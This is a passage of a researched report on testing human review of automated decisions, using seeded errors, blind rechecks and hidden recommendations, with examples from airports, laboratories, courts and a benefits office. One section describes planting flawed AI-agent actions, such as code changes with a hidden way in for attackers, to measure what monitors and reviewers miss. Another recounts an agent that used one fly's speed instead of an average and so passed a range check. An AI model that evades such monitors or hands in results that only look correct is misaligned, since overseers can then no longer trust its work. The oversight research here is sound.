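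None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether judging first prevents authority erosion. The meal task took about 15 minutes and the diagnosis sessions an hour. The radiologists' opinions of the AI shifted even within 40 images. At the start, the two groups differed by less than 10 percentage points in how often they found it useful, but by the last five images, those who judged first found it useful less often, by as much as 30 points.

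Caseworkers who use the procedure for months might come to ignore the software, or they might enter a quick guess and wait for its answer. If the log starts to show first answers entered within seconds of opening the file, caseworkers may be guessing. As with any gate, the form should also start blank. The radiologists' form started with a likelihood of 0% for every finding, and about three-quarters of the answers stayed there. Most findings really were absent, so Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether a radiologist had judged the likelihood to be zero or had just left the default in place.

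### When judging first is worth the time

The procedure suits decisions where the person can assess the case unaided, missing an error does much more harm than overturning a correct answer, and a disagreement leads to new evidence. The 60 stopped payments that the benefits office handles each week fit this description well. If the caseworker's first answer differs from the software's, the caseworker should phone the claimant or have a colleague read the file without seeing either answer. The radiologists' behaviour suggests that the office should make this step compulsory, because people who have already committed to an answer may not seek help.

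Following up disagreements takes time even if recording a first answer doesn't. If caseworkers used the procedure for every case they decide, they would disagree with the software in about one case in eight. At 10 minutes per disagreement, the average case would take 13.2 minutes instead of 12, and the office could decide 272 cases a week instead of 300. To catch as many errors a week as before, caseworkers would have to raise their catch rate from 40% to 44%, or from 80% to 88%. Going from 40% to 44% seems achievable with a phone call, but going from 80% to 88% is much harder.

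An office could also use the procedure on a small sample of cases, mainly to create a record and to keep caseworkers in practice at deciding unaided. A sample of 30 cases a week would produce only about four disagreements, or 40 minutes of follow-up.

Asking people to judge first is a poor use of time in emergencies, and when the software is far more accurate than they are and they have no separate evidence. In the benefits office, caseworkers asked to judge the 200 weekly changes in benefit amount before seeing the software's answer would mostly be guessing.

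## Monitoring acceptance rates and what they hide

Suppose two reviewers receive the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and both have an acceptance rate of 97%. The first rejects exactly the 30 wrong ones. The second rejects 30 at random, and so catches about one wrong recommendation, accepts the other 29 and overturns 29 correct ones.

The rate depends on the share of recommendations that are wrong (*p*), the false rejection rate (*f*) and the catch rate (*h*):

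acceptance rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p*(1 − *h*)

The first term is the share of recommendations that are correct and accepted, and the second is the share that are wrong and accepted. For the first reviewer, *f* is 0% and *h* is 100%, while for the second both are 3%. An office that knows only its acceptance rate has one equation with three unknowns. Even if it learned that 3% of its recommendations were wrong, an acceptance rate of 97% would be consistent with any catch rate from 0 to 100%.

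When errors are rare, the catch rate also has little effect on the acceptance rate. At an error rate of 3%, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% raises the acceptance rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which a manager could easily overlook.

### Using the rate to spot a change

The acceptance rate is still worth recording, because it costs nothing, covers every case and can show that something has changed. Take the benefits office before it introduced gates, when its caseworkers answered all 1,000 recommendations a week, and suppose they rejected 30 on average. The number would vary by chance even if nothing changed, with a standard deviation of:

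√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 5.4

The office can set *control limits* three standard deviations above and below the average, at about 46 and 14. Fewer than 14 rejections would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 weeks, so such a week is a good reason to look for a cause. The calculation assumes that cases are independent. If one faulty setting can produce ten wrong recommendations in a day, rejections will cluster and the weekly counts will vary more, so the office should compare the limits with a few months of real counts.

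A slow decline can stay inside the limits for some time. If rejections fell to an average of 18 a week, only about one week in seven would have fewer than 14. A second rule, to investigate after eight weeks in a row below 30, would almost certainly detect that decline within about two months. The office also has to keep the average of 30 fixed. If it recalculates the average from the latest three months, the figure will fall along with the caseworkers' effort and the alarm may never go off.

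The limits are less useful when there are few cases. If only 300 cases a week had gates and the office expected 10 rejections, a week would count as unusually low only if it had no rejections. Over four weeks, the office would expect 40 rejections, and fewer than 22 would count as unusually low.

A signal can appear even when caseworkers are still checking recommendations. The software may have improved, or the month may have brought many simple cases. A change in the benefit rules may have removed a common source of dispute, or the caseworker who rejects the most recommendations may have been on holiday. Caseworkers may also have stopped rejecting correct recommendations, which would be an improvement. The office can test most of these explanations in a day by looking at the dates of software updates, the rota, and the acceptance rate within each type of case.

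If none of them is obvious, the count can't settle the matter. In each row of this table, caseworkers also reject six correct recommendations a week:

| What happened | Wrong recommendations | Catch rate | Total rejections | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 30 | 80% | 30 | 6 |
| The software improved | 15 | 80% | 18 | 3 |
| Caseworkers checked less | 30 | 40% | 18 | 18 |
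| The software got worse and caseworkers checked less | 60 | 40% | 30 | 36 |

Rejections fall to 18 whether the software improves or caseworkers become careless. In the last row, the number of rejections doesn't change, even though six times as many errors get through as before.

### Estimating the missing quantities

The false rejection rate is fairly easy to estimate, because rejections are few. A colleague can recheck all of them and count how many of the recommendations were correct. Errors among the hundreds of accepted cases are harder to count.

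*Seeded errors* are known wrong recommendations that the office places among the real ones. The share that caseworkers reject estimates their catch rate. If they catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 69% to 91%. That is precise enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%, but not from one of 75%. The office should leave seeded errors out of its acceptance rate.

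In *blind second decisions*, a colleague decides a random sample of real accepted cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first caseworker's answer. This avoids the need to invent errors, but finding real ones takes a large sample. If 6 of 970 accepted recommendations are wrong, a sample of 100 has a better than even chance of containing none of them.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes second decisions of this kind in Houston. When two examiners there compare bullets or cartridge cases, the second can normally read the first one's notes and conclusions. The laboratory hid them in 40 examinations, and the examiners disagreed in eight. They settled all eight by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often examiners disagree when the notes are visible, so the effect of hiding them is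 unknown, but disagreement in one examination out of five would be a lot for visible notes to suppress.

*Random withholding* means hiding the software's recommendation in randomly chosen cases and recording how often people still reach the answer it recommended. Unlike seeds and second decisions, it measures how much the software influences decisions.

The office can also sort files by difficulty beforehand, for instance by whether the documents contradict each other, and compare review times. Someone who reads the files should take longer over the contradictory ones. If a caseworker spends four minutes on each file of either kind, they are probably reading neither kind properly. This measure takes little effort and covers every case, but it doesn't show whether the extra time led to a better answer.

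### Fictitious weapons and disguised blood samples

Airports use seeded errors on a large scale. Many X-ray machines occasionally project a picture of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and the machine shows at once whether it was a test. The tests measure performance and are meant to keep screeners alert, since they hardly ever see a real bomb.

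In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, in which the airport sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items in their bags. A projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. Performance on seeds can therefore indicate how well screeners detect real threats.

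Comparing individuals, however, takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues calculated *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, required 93 projections per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. When a score has consequences for the screener, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324 projections. A caseworker receiving two seeds a week would need about three years to reach 300. The benefits office should therefore use seeds to judge its gate, not to rank its two caseworkers.

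Seeds can also show when checking gets worse. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate of screeners with a high workload on projected items began to fall after ten minutes, first by 2% and then faster as the shift went on.

U.S. airport security directors must review the results every month and send any screener below a target percentage for extra training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). But GAO also found that airports weren't sending complete results to the national database. Some software was incompatible and uploads weren't automatic, so the security agency could make only limited use of the results to improve training. The agency later fixed the problem.

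Medical laboratories also have to analyse samples whose correct results the tester already knows, and they usually know which samples are tests. In *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) sent the same blood samples to up to 42 laboratories, both openly as tests and disguised as ordinary patients' samples. Of the open results, 4.5% were unacceptable, compared with 17.7% of the disguised ones.

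In the first phase of that study, seven of 22 laboratories failed the disguised samples but passed the open ones. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories took special care with samples they knew were tests, though the researchers thought most of the differences were too small to matter clinically. An office that tells its caseworkers which cases are tests will likewise measure their best effort, which may be far from what ordinary claimants get.

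The Houston laboratory tried to avoid this by sending its own analysts fictitious cases. By the end of 2018 it aimed for these to make up about 5% of each section's caseload. Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. The perfect score could mean excellent work or easy tests. Some of the criteria were also lenient. For example, if no fingerprint appeared on an object, the case still counted as satisfactory when the analyst had used the right sequence of techniques.

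The only unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the tests. In one case, staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both. The benefits office should therefore have a second person confirm that each seed is wrong before using it.

### Seeded flaws at AI companies

In a 2026 proposal for AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues cite the tests at airports and clinical laboratories as precedents and suggest two measures based on planted flaws. For the review of everyday work, a company would plant flaws in its AI agents' activity, such as a code change containing a hidden way in for attackers, and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. For decisions reserved for people, such as approving a large training run, it would report how many deliberately flawed proposals the human approvers override.

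Outside testers have planted failures to see what the automated monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. The closest result is Anthropic's experiment with planted commands in Claude Code, which tested users approving an agent's actions.

The miss rate for flaws planted in everyday work combines flaws that no one saw with flaws that a reviewer saw but didn't catch. At Anthropic, people read so few of the flagged records that a planted flaw would probably never reach a person. A high miss rate would then reflect how few records people see, and could hide how well or badly they review those few. Companies should also report the catch rate for planted flaws that a person looked at.

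Reserved decisions are rare, so a company has few occasions to test approvers with flawed proposals. Skilled people would also need a long time to write a believable proposal for a training run. If a company ran ten tests a year and its approvers caught eight, the estimated catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. Ten tests would still be informative if approvers passed most of the flawed proposals, because that would be very unlikely if they normally caught 80%.

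### Hiding recommendations from a judge

Random withholding has had a trial in a real court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether people who have been arrested can go home on a signed promise to return or must deposit cash bail. A risk assessment based on age and criminal history produces a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw it. Because the researchers had the recommendation for every case, they could also compare it with decisions the judge had made without it. Their figures give these results:

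| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when it was cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Matched when it was release on a signature | 85% | 89% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The 75.5% agreement rate overstates how often the judge followed the software, because the judge would have made the same choice in about 70% of cases anyway. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. It could have changed a larger share of individual decisions, since changes towards and away from the recommendation partly cancel out. The overall share of people who had to pay bail hardly changed, so comparing only those totals would have missed the effect.

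It is harder to tell whether the recommendations improved the decisions. If the judge requires bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by comparing the two groups. In each group, the number of people who had to pay bail needlessly equals the number who would have behaved well if released on a signature, minus the number who were released that way and did behave well. The court can observe only the second number, but random assignment makes the first about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's result from the other's.

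Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. The judge also did not reliably pick the right recommendations to reject. Following every recommendation would have been worse, mainly because more people would have had to pay bail needlessly. They use interim data to illustrate their method, so the final results may differ.

The benefits office could hide the recommendation in 30 of its 300 gated cases a week. After 13 weeks it would have 390 decisions made without the recommendation, enough to measure agreement to within about three percentage points. Suppose caseworkers agree with the software in 97% of cases when they see its recommendation. If they agree in 95% of cases when it is hidden, they mostly reach the same answers by themselves. If they agree in only 70%, seeing the recommendation changes the decision in about a quarter of cases. This could still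 be good for claimants if the software is more accurate than the caseworkers, so the office also needs seeds or second decisions to check accuracy. It should hide recommendations only where caseworkers can decide safely without them.

### How monitoring goes wrong

A manager who worries about a 99% acceptance rate may order caseworkers to reject at least 3% of cases. Caseworkers who have no time to read the files can meet this quota by rejecting cases at random, like the second reviewer. About 29 of every 30 rejections would then overturn or delay a correct decision on someone's claim, while the acceptance rate would look healthy. The quota also removes the rate's one good use, because the rate will no longer change when caseworkers check files more or less carefully.

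Reviewers can learn to recognise the tests. GAO found in 2019 that the person coordinating a covert test at an American airport sometimes stood at the checkpoint, which may have warned the screeners. Analysts at the Houston laboratory noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and one examiner thought that a gun "smelled familiar". The laboratory gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for each test they identified and charged them $1 for a wrong guess. This rewards analysts for hunting for tests, but it also shows the laboratory which tests to improve. The benefits office could ask caseworkers to report suspected seeds and exclude any they recognised from the catch rate.

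Seeds may also be easier than real errors. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found 79% of the real items in covert tests but a higher share of the projected ones, and that share approached or passed 90% in the later years. They couldn't tell how much of that rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the pictures. They recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average score nears 90%, because scores that high no longer separate good screeners from very good ones.

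The benefits office can make its seeds realistic by copying errors that claimants exposed on appeal, with the names and details changed. But it can't copy kinds of errors that nobody has noticed, so the catch rate for seeds is probably higher than the catch rate for real errors.

Finally, a seed can disrupt real operations. In April 2006 a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like a bomb on the X-ray screen. *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (Schneier, 2006) explains that the software normally displays "This is a test" after a short delay, but this time it didn't. Staff searched the bags on the belt, found nothing and evacuated the airport. AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* reports that checkpoints closed for two hours and at least 120 flights were affected.

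In Atlanta, the harm came from a seed that the screener caught and handled correctly. The benefits office therefore has to make sure that a seed does no harm whether the caseworker catches it or misses it. Its seeds should concern invented claimants, and the payment system should not process them. The test should end as soon as the caseworker answers, before anyone sends a letter or opens a fraud investigation. Since caseworkers sometimes phone claimants, a colleague has to answer the invented claimant's number. The Houston laboratory similarly kept its fictitious fingerprints and DNA profiles out of national databases, and told police officers when it had used their names so that they would know what to say if an analyst called.

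### A monthly report

The benefits office can report its results on one page. This example assumes that caseworkers decide 300 gated cases a week, ten of which contain a serious error, and that they normally catch eight of those errors and reject two correct recommendations.

| Measure | Normal result | Threshold | What the office does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections in the last four weeks | 40 of 1,200 | Fewer than 22 or more than 58 | Checks software updates, case types and the rota within a week. If they don't explain it, doubles the number of seeds. |
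| Wrong rejections in the last four weeks | 8 | More than 16 | Reads the reasons given and looks for a rule that caseworkers misunderstand |
| Seeded errors caught in the last 13 weeks | 40 of 50 | Fewer than 35 | Adds 25 seeds the next month and examines the ones missed |
| | | Fewer than 32 | Treats the gate as failing and starts to repair it |
| Serious errors found by blind second decisions in the last 13 weeks | 1 in 130 accepted cases | 4 or more | Rechecks all recent approvals of the same kind |
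| Agreement with the software, shown minus hidden, in the last 13 weeks | 9 points | More than 14 points | Has a colleague decide the hidden cases in which caseworker and software differed |
| Median review time, contradictory files minus simple ones | 6 minutes | Less than 2 minutes | Watches reviews for an afternoon and checks the workload |
| Seeds recognised as tests | 1 in 20 | More than 1 in 10 | Replaces the seeds and leaves the recognised ones out |

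The office should set the thresholds before it sees any results, or someone will find a reason to accept a poor one. Some false alarms are inevitable. Caseworkers with a true catch rate of 80% would still catch fewer than 35 of 50 seeds about 3% of the time, so a result below that threshold leads only to more testing. They would catch fewer than 32 only about 0.25% of the time.

Several measures together are more informative than any one of them. If rejections fall but caseworkers still catch the seeded errors, the software has probably improved or the cases have become easier. If rejections and the catch rate for seeded errors both fall, the caseworkers are probably checking less. If the catch rate stays high but second decisions turn up more errors, the seeded errors may have become too easy to spot.

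Each week's four seeds, ten blind second decisions and ten rechecked rejections take 12 minutes each, or about five hours in total. Hiding recommendations requires no extra reviews, because caseworkers decide those cases anyway. If the five hours came out of the office's existing 60, it would decide 24 fewer gated cases a week. At £2,000 per serious error, the lost reviews would cost claimants about £1,280 a week, while a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40% would cost them more than £7,000 a week. Monitoring would pay for itself if it shortened such a decline by about nine weeks in a year. An office with a smaller caseload or less serious errors might reasonably use only the seeds and the figures its log provides without extra reviews.

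The report should go to someone who can change the staffing or suspend the gate. The caseworkers' supervisor may be a poor choice, since a bad result could reflect poorly on the workload the supervisor set.

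## Repairing a failed gate or removing it

Suppose managers at the benefits office kept adding kinds of case to its gate, until the two caseworkers had to review 600 cases a week instead of 300, with six minutes for each. The office then tests them with 50 seeded errors, and they catch seven, or 14%. The 95% interval is about 7% to 26%, so bad luck can't explain the low rate. The office now has to repair the gate or remove it. Until it does, it should tell claimants which facts the software relied on and make it easy to object, because the caseworkers are unlikely to catch an error in their case.

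### Repairs in order of cost

Researchers have tested few of the possible repairs in real workplaces. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says experiments in this field are typically short laboratory studies, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says the controlled ones mostly use artificial checking tasks. An office that repairs a gate therefore has to measure the results itself.

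The cheapest repair is to remove the least important cases from the gate so that reviewers have fewer to check. Suppose the 300 cases that managers added contain nine errors a week, each costing a claimant £100. Caseworkers who catch 14% of errors find one or two of the nine, so removing these cases from the gate costs claimants about £130 a week. The caseworkers then have 12 minutes instead of six for each of the more serious cases. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green*). Nobody has shown how much the catch rate rises when the caseload halves, but the other repairs can't achieve much if reviewers have no time to read the cases.

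Next, the approval screen can show evidence from outside the software, though that may not be enough. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which students watched gauges and a map in a simulated cockpit with help from an automated aid. The researchers told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instruments, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of those instructions.

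People also need a reason to look at the evidence. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who had read about possible system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly. Seeing failures during training can have a similar effect, so the benefits office could spend an hour a month showing caseworkers real errors that claimants exposed on appeal.

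Feedback may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses 74 earlier studies of people working with AI. When participants got both an explanation from the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out, the person and AI together tended to do better than either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Because this compares different studies, some other difference between them may explain the result. Feedback on every case could make caseworkers slower to report rare errors, so it seems safer to tell them mainly about the errors they missed.

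Making refusal as easy as approval takes a few days of software work and a review of the office's targets. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, oversight is real only if overriding the system carries no career penalty under a throughput metric. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on a refusal shouldn't fall behind a colleague who approves everything. But making refusal easier may also lead to more wrong refusals, so after this repair the office has to check its false rejection rate as well as its catch rate.

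Rotation takes more effort, because someone else has to learn the job. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, and adding enforced breaks, but they report no trials of these measures with people who supervise AI agents. Breaks could plausibly help in work that resembles airport screening, where a heavy workload can lower hit rates within minutes. Putting a second person in front of the same screen has had disappointing results. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

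Regular practice without the software is meant to preserve skill. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to worry that people lose skill when they rely on software, but it didn't test whether practice prevents this. An office that already hides some recommendations to measure the software's influence can provide the practice with almost no extra work. If it hides 30 a week, each caseworker decides 15 cases unaided.

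### Making people answer for their decisions

Accountability is the most expensive repair, because someone has to examine the decisions. It has also produced the most contradictory experiments.

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance, though pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more. Kupfer and colleagues summarise a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which automation bias fell when participants were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

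Shah and Bliss, in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friendly forces from enemies. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared when the researchers held students accountable. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, however, telling participants they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more.

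People can easily read a sentence about responsibility and forget it, but someone who expects questions about a decision has a reason to prepare answers. That could explain the recruitment result. The professional pilots may have felt accountable before the experiment began, since they answer for real passengers at work. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been more conscientious and would have checked more anyway. On this evidence, a box reading "I take responsibility for this decision" is probably useless, but a regular conversation about actual cases might work.

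If managers ask caseworkers only about decisions that turned out badly, caseworkers learn that following the software is the safer choice, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Managers can also misjudge who caused a bad outcome. According to *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), outside observers may overestimate a user's contribution and blame someone who was right to trust a very good system.

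The office should therefore pick approvals and rejections at random, ask the caseworker which fact settled each case, and judge the answer by what the file showed at the time. Reviewing ten cases a week would take about four hours, including a second reading of each file and a half-hour talk with each caseworker. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer can reuse the data to rate performance. The office should agree with its staff beforehand not to use the data that way.

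### When to measure again

The experiments don't show how long a repair takes to work, but the office needs enough seeds to tell whether it has worked. With 50 seeds before a repair and 50 new ones after it, the office has a better than four in five chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 40%, but would probably miss a rise to 25%. At ten seeds a week, the 50 seeds after the repair take five weeks.

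| Repair | Cost to the office | First useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases | None | 5 weeks |
| Independent evidence, with examples of errors | A software change and an hour of training a month | 5 weeks |
| Equal effort for yes and no | A software change | 5 weeks, with a check on false rejections |
| Rotation and breaks | Handovers, and training for a colleague | 3 months |
| Unaided practice | Little, if the office already hides some recommendations | 6 months |
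| Accountability for quality | About 4 hours a week | 3 months |

Fewer cases, better evidence and easier refusals change a caseworker's work from the first day, so the office can introduce them together and measure their combined effect once. It won't learn which change helped, but claimants benefit sooner. The length of the longer waits is a matter of judgement. They are there because habits and skills change slowly, and because people may try harder for a few weeks just because something is new. A good result after five weeks therefore needs confirming after six months.

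The office should also set a deadline for repairs before it starts them, such as six months from the first bad result. Otherwise it could keep trying repairs while the gate goes on failing.

### The test for removal

A reviewer who catches some errors can still make decisions worse by overturning correct recommendations. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, therefore says that effective oversight should reduce the risks that human intervention introduces.

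Without a gate, the share of wrong decisions is *p*, the software's error rate. Suppose that rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, and rejecting a correct one to a wrong decision. With catch rate *h* and false rejection rate *f*, the share of wrong decisions after review is:

*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first part is the number of errors reviewers miss, and the second is the number they add. The table compares three arrangements for 1,000 recommendations, of which 3% are wrong. The failed gate has a catch rate of 13.6%, the same as the testers' in the Claude Code experiment, and an assumed false rejection rate of 2%. The working gate has a catch rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 1%.

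| | Errors missed | Errors added | Total | Total if each missed error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Failed gate | 26 | 19 | 45 | 279 |
| Working gate | 6 | 10 | 16 | 70 |

If both kinds of error do equal harm, the failed gate raises the error rate from 3% to about 4.5%, and the working gate lowers it to about 1.6%. A gate with a false rejection rate of 2% would need a catch rate of about 65% to break even. The benefits office's tests with seeds indicate a catch rate of at most about 26%. If its false rejection rate is also 2%, the office can conclude without further testing that its gate adds more errors than it prevents.

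There are 32 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so lowering the false rejection rate by one percentage point does as much good as raising the catch rate by 32 points. An office might achieve that one-point reduction by requiring caseworkers to phone the claimant or ask a colleague before they overturn a recommendation. However, this rule would break the principle of equal effort and could also lower the catch rate.

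A gate reduces the number of errors only if the software's error rate is above:

*f* / (*f* + *h*)

The failed gate does more harm than good when the software's error rate is below about 13%, and the working gate does when the rate is below 1.2%. If an update cut the error rate from 3% to 1%, even the working gate would begin to do harm, although its reviewers were as good as before. The office therefore has to repeat the test whenever the software improves.

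The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. If a missed error does *k* times as much harm as an added one, the gate reduces total harm when:

*k* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*ph*)

The failed gate passes this test when *k* is above about 4.8. A wrongful eviction may well be more than five times as bad as one extra month of a benefit that should have ended. When *k* is 10 (the last column of the table), the failed gate reduces total harm by only 7%. *k* may be below 1 in work such as urgent treatment, where wrongly refusing to act is the greater danger. The working gate stops being useful when an added error does about two and a half times as much harm as a missed one.

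Passing the test isn't enough to justify a gate, because two caseworkers who prevent 7% of the harm at the gate might prevent more by hearing appeals or phoning claimants. An automated check may also prevent more harm than either use of their time. Anthropic replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code with a classifier that had caught far more of the planted commands than people did.

Another option is to remove the software's recommendations, but Skitka's experiment gives a reason not to do so too quickly. On average, students with the automated aid missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2 of them. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

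### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares the performance of people, AI and the two together across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI, much as they would at a decision gate.

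The average hides a sharp division. Where people alone did better than the AI, combining them beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone did better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one earlier study, which kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same. Two of them gave these results:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
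|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a gate will tend to fail where the software is better at the task than the reviewer, which is also where organisations most want to use it.

These experiments mostly predate generative AI, and their result was less stable than the headline figure suggests. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

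The researchers estimated the loss relative to the better performer from only 171 of the 1,955 effects they collected, because few experiments test the AI by itself. Results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 sampled papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, the same pattern appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

Other recent studies found more benefit from human involvement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits from human-AI teams, usually on short tasks and without following patients' outcomes. This is compatible with the meta-analyses, since a team can do better than the doctor alone but worse than the software alone. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams assess whether published social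 science findings were reproducible. Teams that let AI lead did worse than teams that used it as an assistant, which did no better than teams working without AI.

An average over hundreds of tasks can't settle whether a benefits office should keep its gate. But the 2026 analysis does make dividing the work more attractive than the usual advice to check more carefully, because combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, and the evidence from the 2024 analysis is also limited. Only three of its experiments had assigned the parts beforehand, and their average gain was not significant. For a benefits office, the 2026 result suggests having the caseworker phone the claimant and the software add up the payslips, instead of having one redo the other's work.

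### Disagreements about human oversight

Researchers who agree that gates often fail draw different conclusions. Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveys 41 policies and concludes that people can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to a human reviewer instead of defending the algorithm, and frontline staff take the blame for errors. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, including by showing evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification. Agencies could automate decisions that need little discretion if the algorithm is trustworthy, and people would still make the decisions that depend on discretion.

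Approval in advance can't foresee a faulty update two years later, so it should lapse when the software changes substantially. A reviewer would at least be present when the update arrives, but Green's argument suggests that a reviewer who catches one error in seven offers little protection, and that the belief that someone is checking discourages others from looking. Australia's Robodebt scheme supports Green here, since more careful clerks would not have corrected the scheme's method of calculating debts.

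Mitchell and colleagues would keep the overseer and redesign the system around what that person needs to think clearly. They want developers to treat those needs as equal in importance to the agent's abilities. They consider the objection that better-aligned AI will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail sometimes.

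This shows that errors will continue, but a reviewer can do net harm even when the software is imperfect. When the software's error rate is 1%, even well-rested caseworkers who catch 80% of its errors can introduce more errors than they remove. The proposal is therefore strongest for tasks where people have information the software lacks, and for agents whose mistakes are still frequent or very harmful.

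Passi and Singh think oversight should not depend so heavily on a single checkpoint. They split it into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it as it works and auditing it afterwards, and they divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. In a biology laboratory they observed, an agent had to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. It used the speed of one fly instead, and the result happened to fall within the permitted range. A reviewer who checked only the final number would have approved it. The scientists found the fault only by examining how the agent had worked.

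Each kind of oversight takes effort, however, as Passi and Singh acknowledge, and people who share a responsibility can each leave it to the others. In one test, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a single geography question, and a user auditing the answer would have had to read them. Passi and Singh recommend showing users a few important cues instead. For example, a biologist can see at a glance whether a plot shows a fly's left and right legs alternating, though the plot can look right even when every label is one frame out. They also want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, inspect its records or demand a rerun, so that people don't leave the responsibility to one another.

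Another option is to automate openly and hold the organisation responsible for the results. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Automating openly is honest, since nobody pretends that a caseworker read the file, and it avoids needless interference. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* notes that users of far superior systems may intervene too often and make results worse.

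If an agency removes the gate, a claimant with an unusual story may have nobody to tell it to, and most people who depend on benefits lack the means to sue a government agency. Supporters of open automation can reply that a caseworker who approves files unread never heard the story either, and that the caseworker's salary would do more good in an appeals office. That reply holds only if the appeals office exists before the agency removes the gate.

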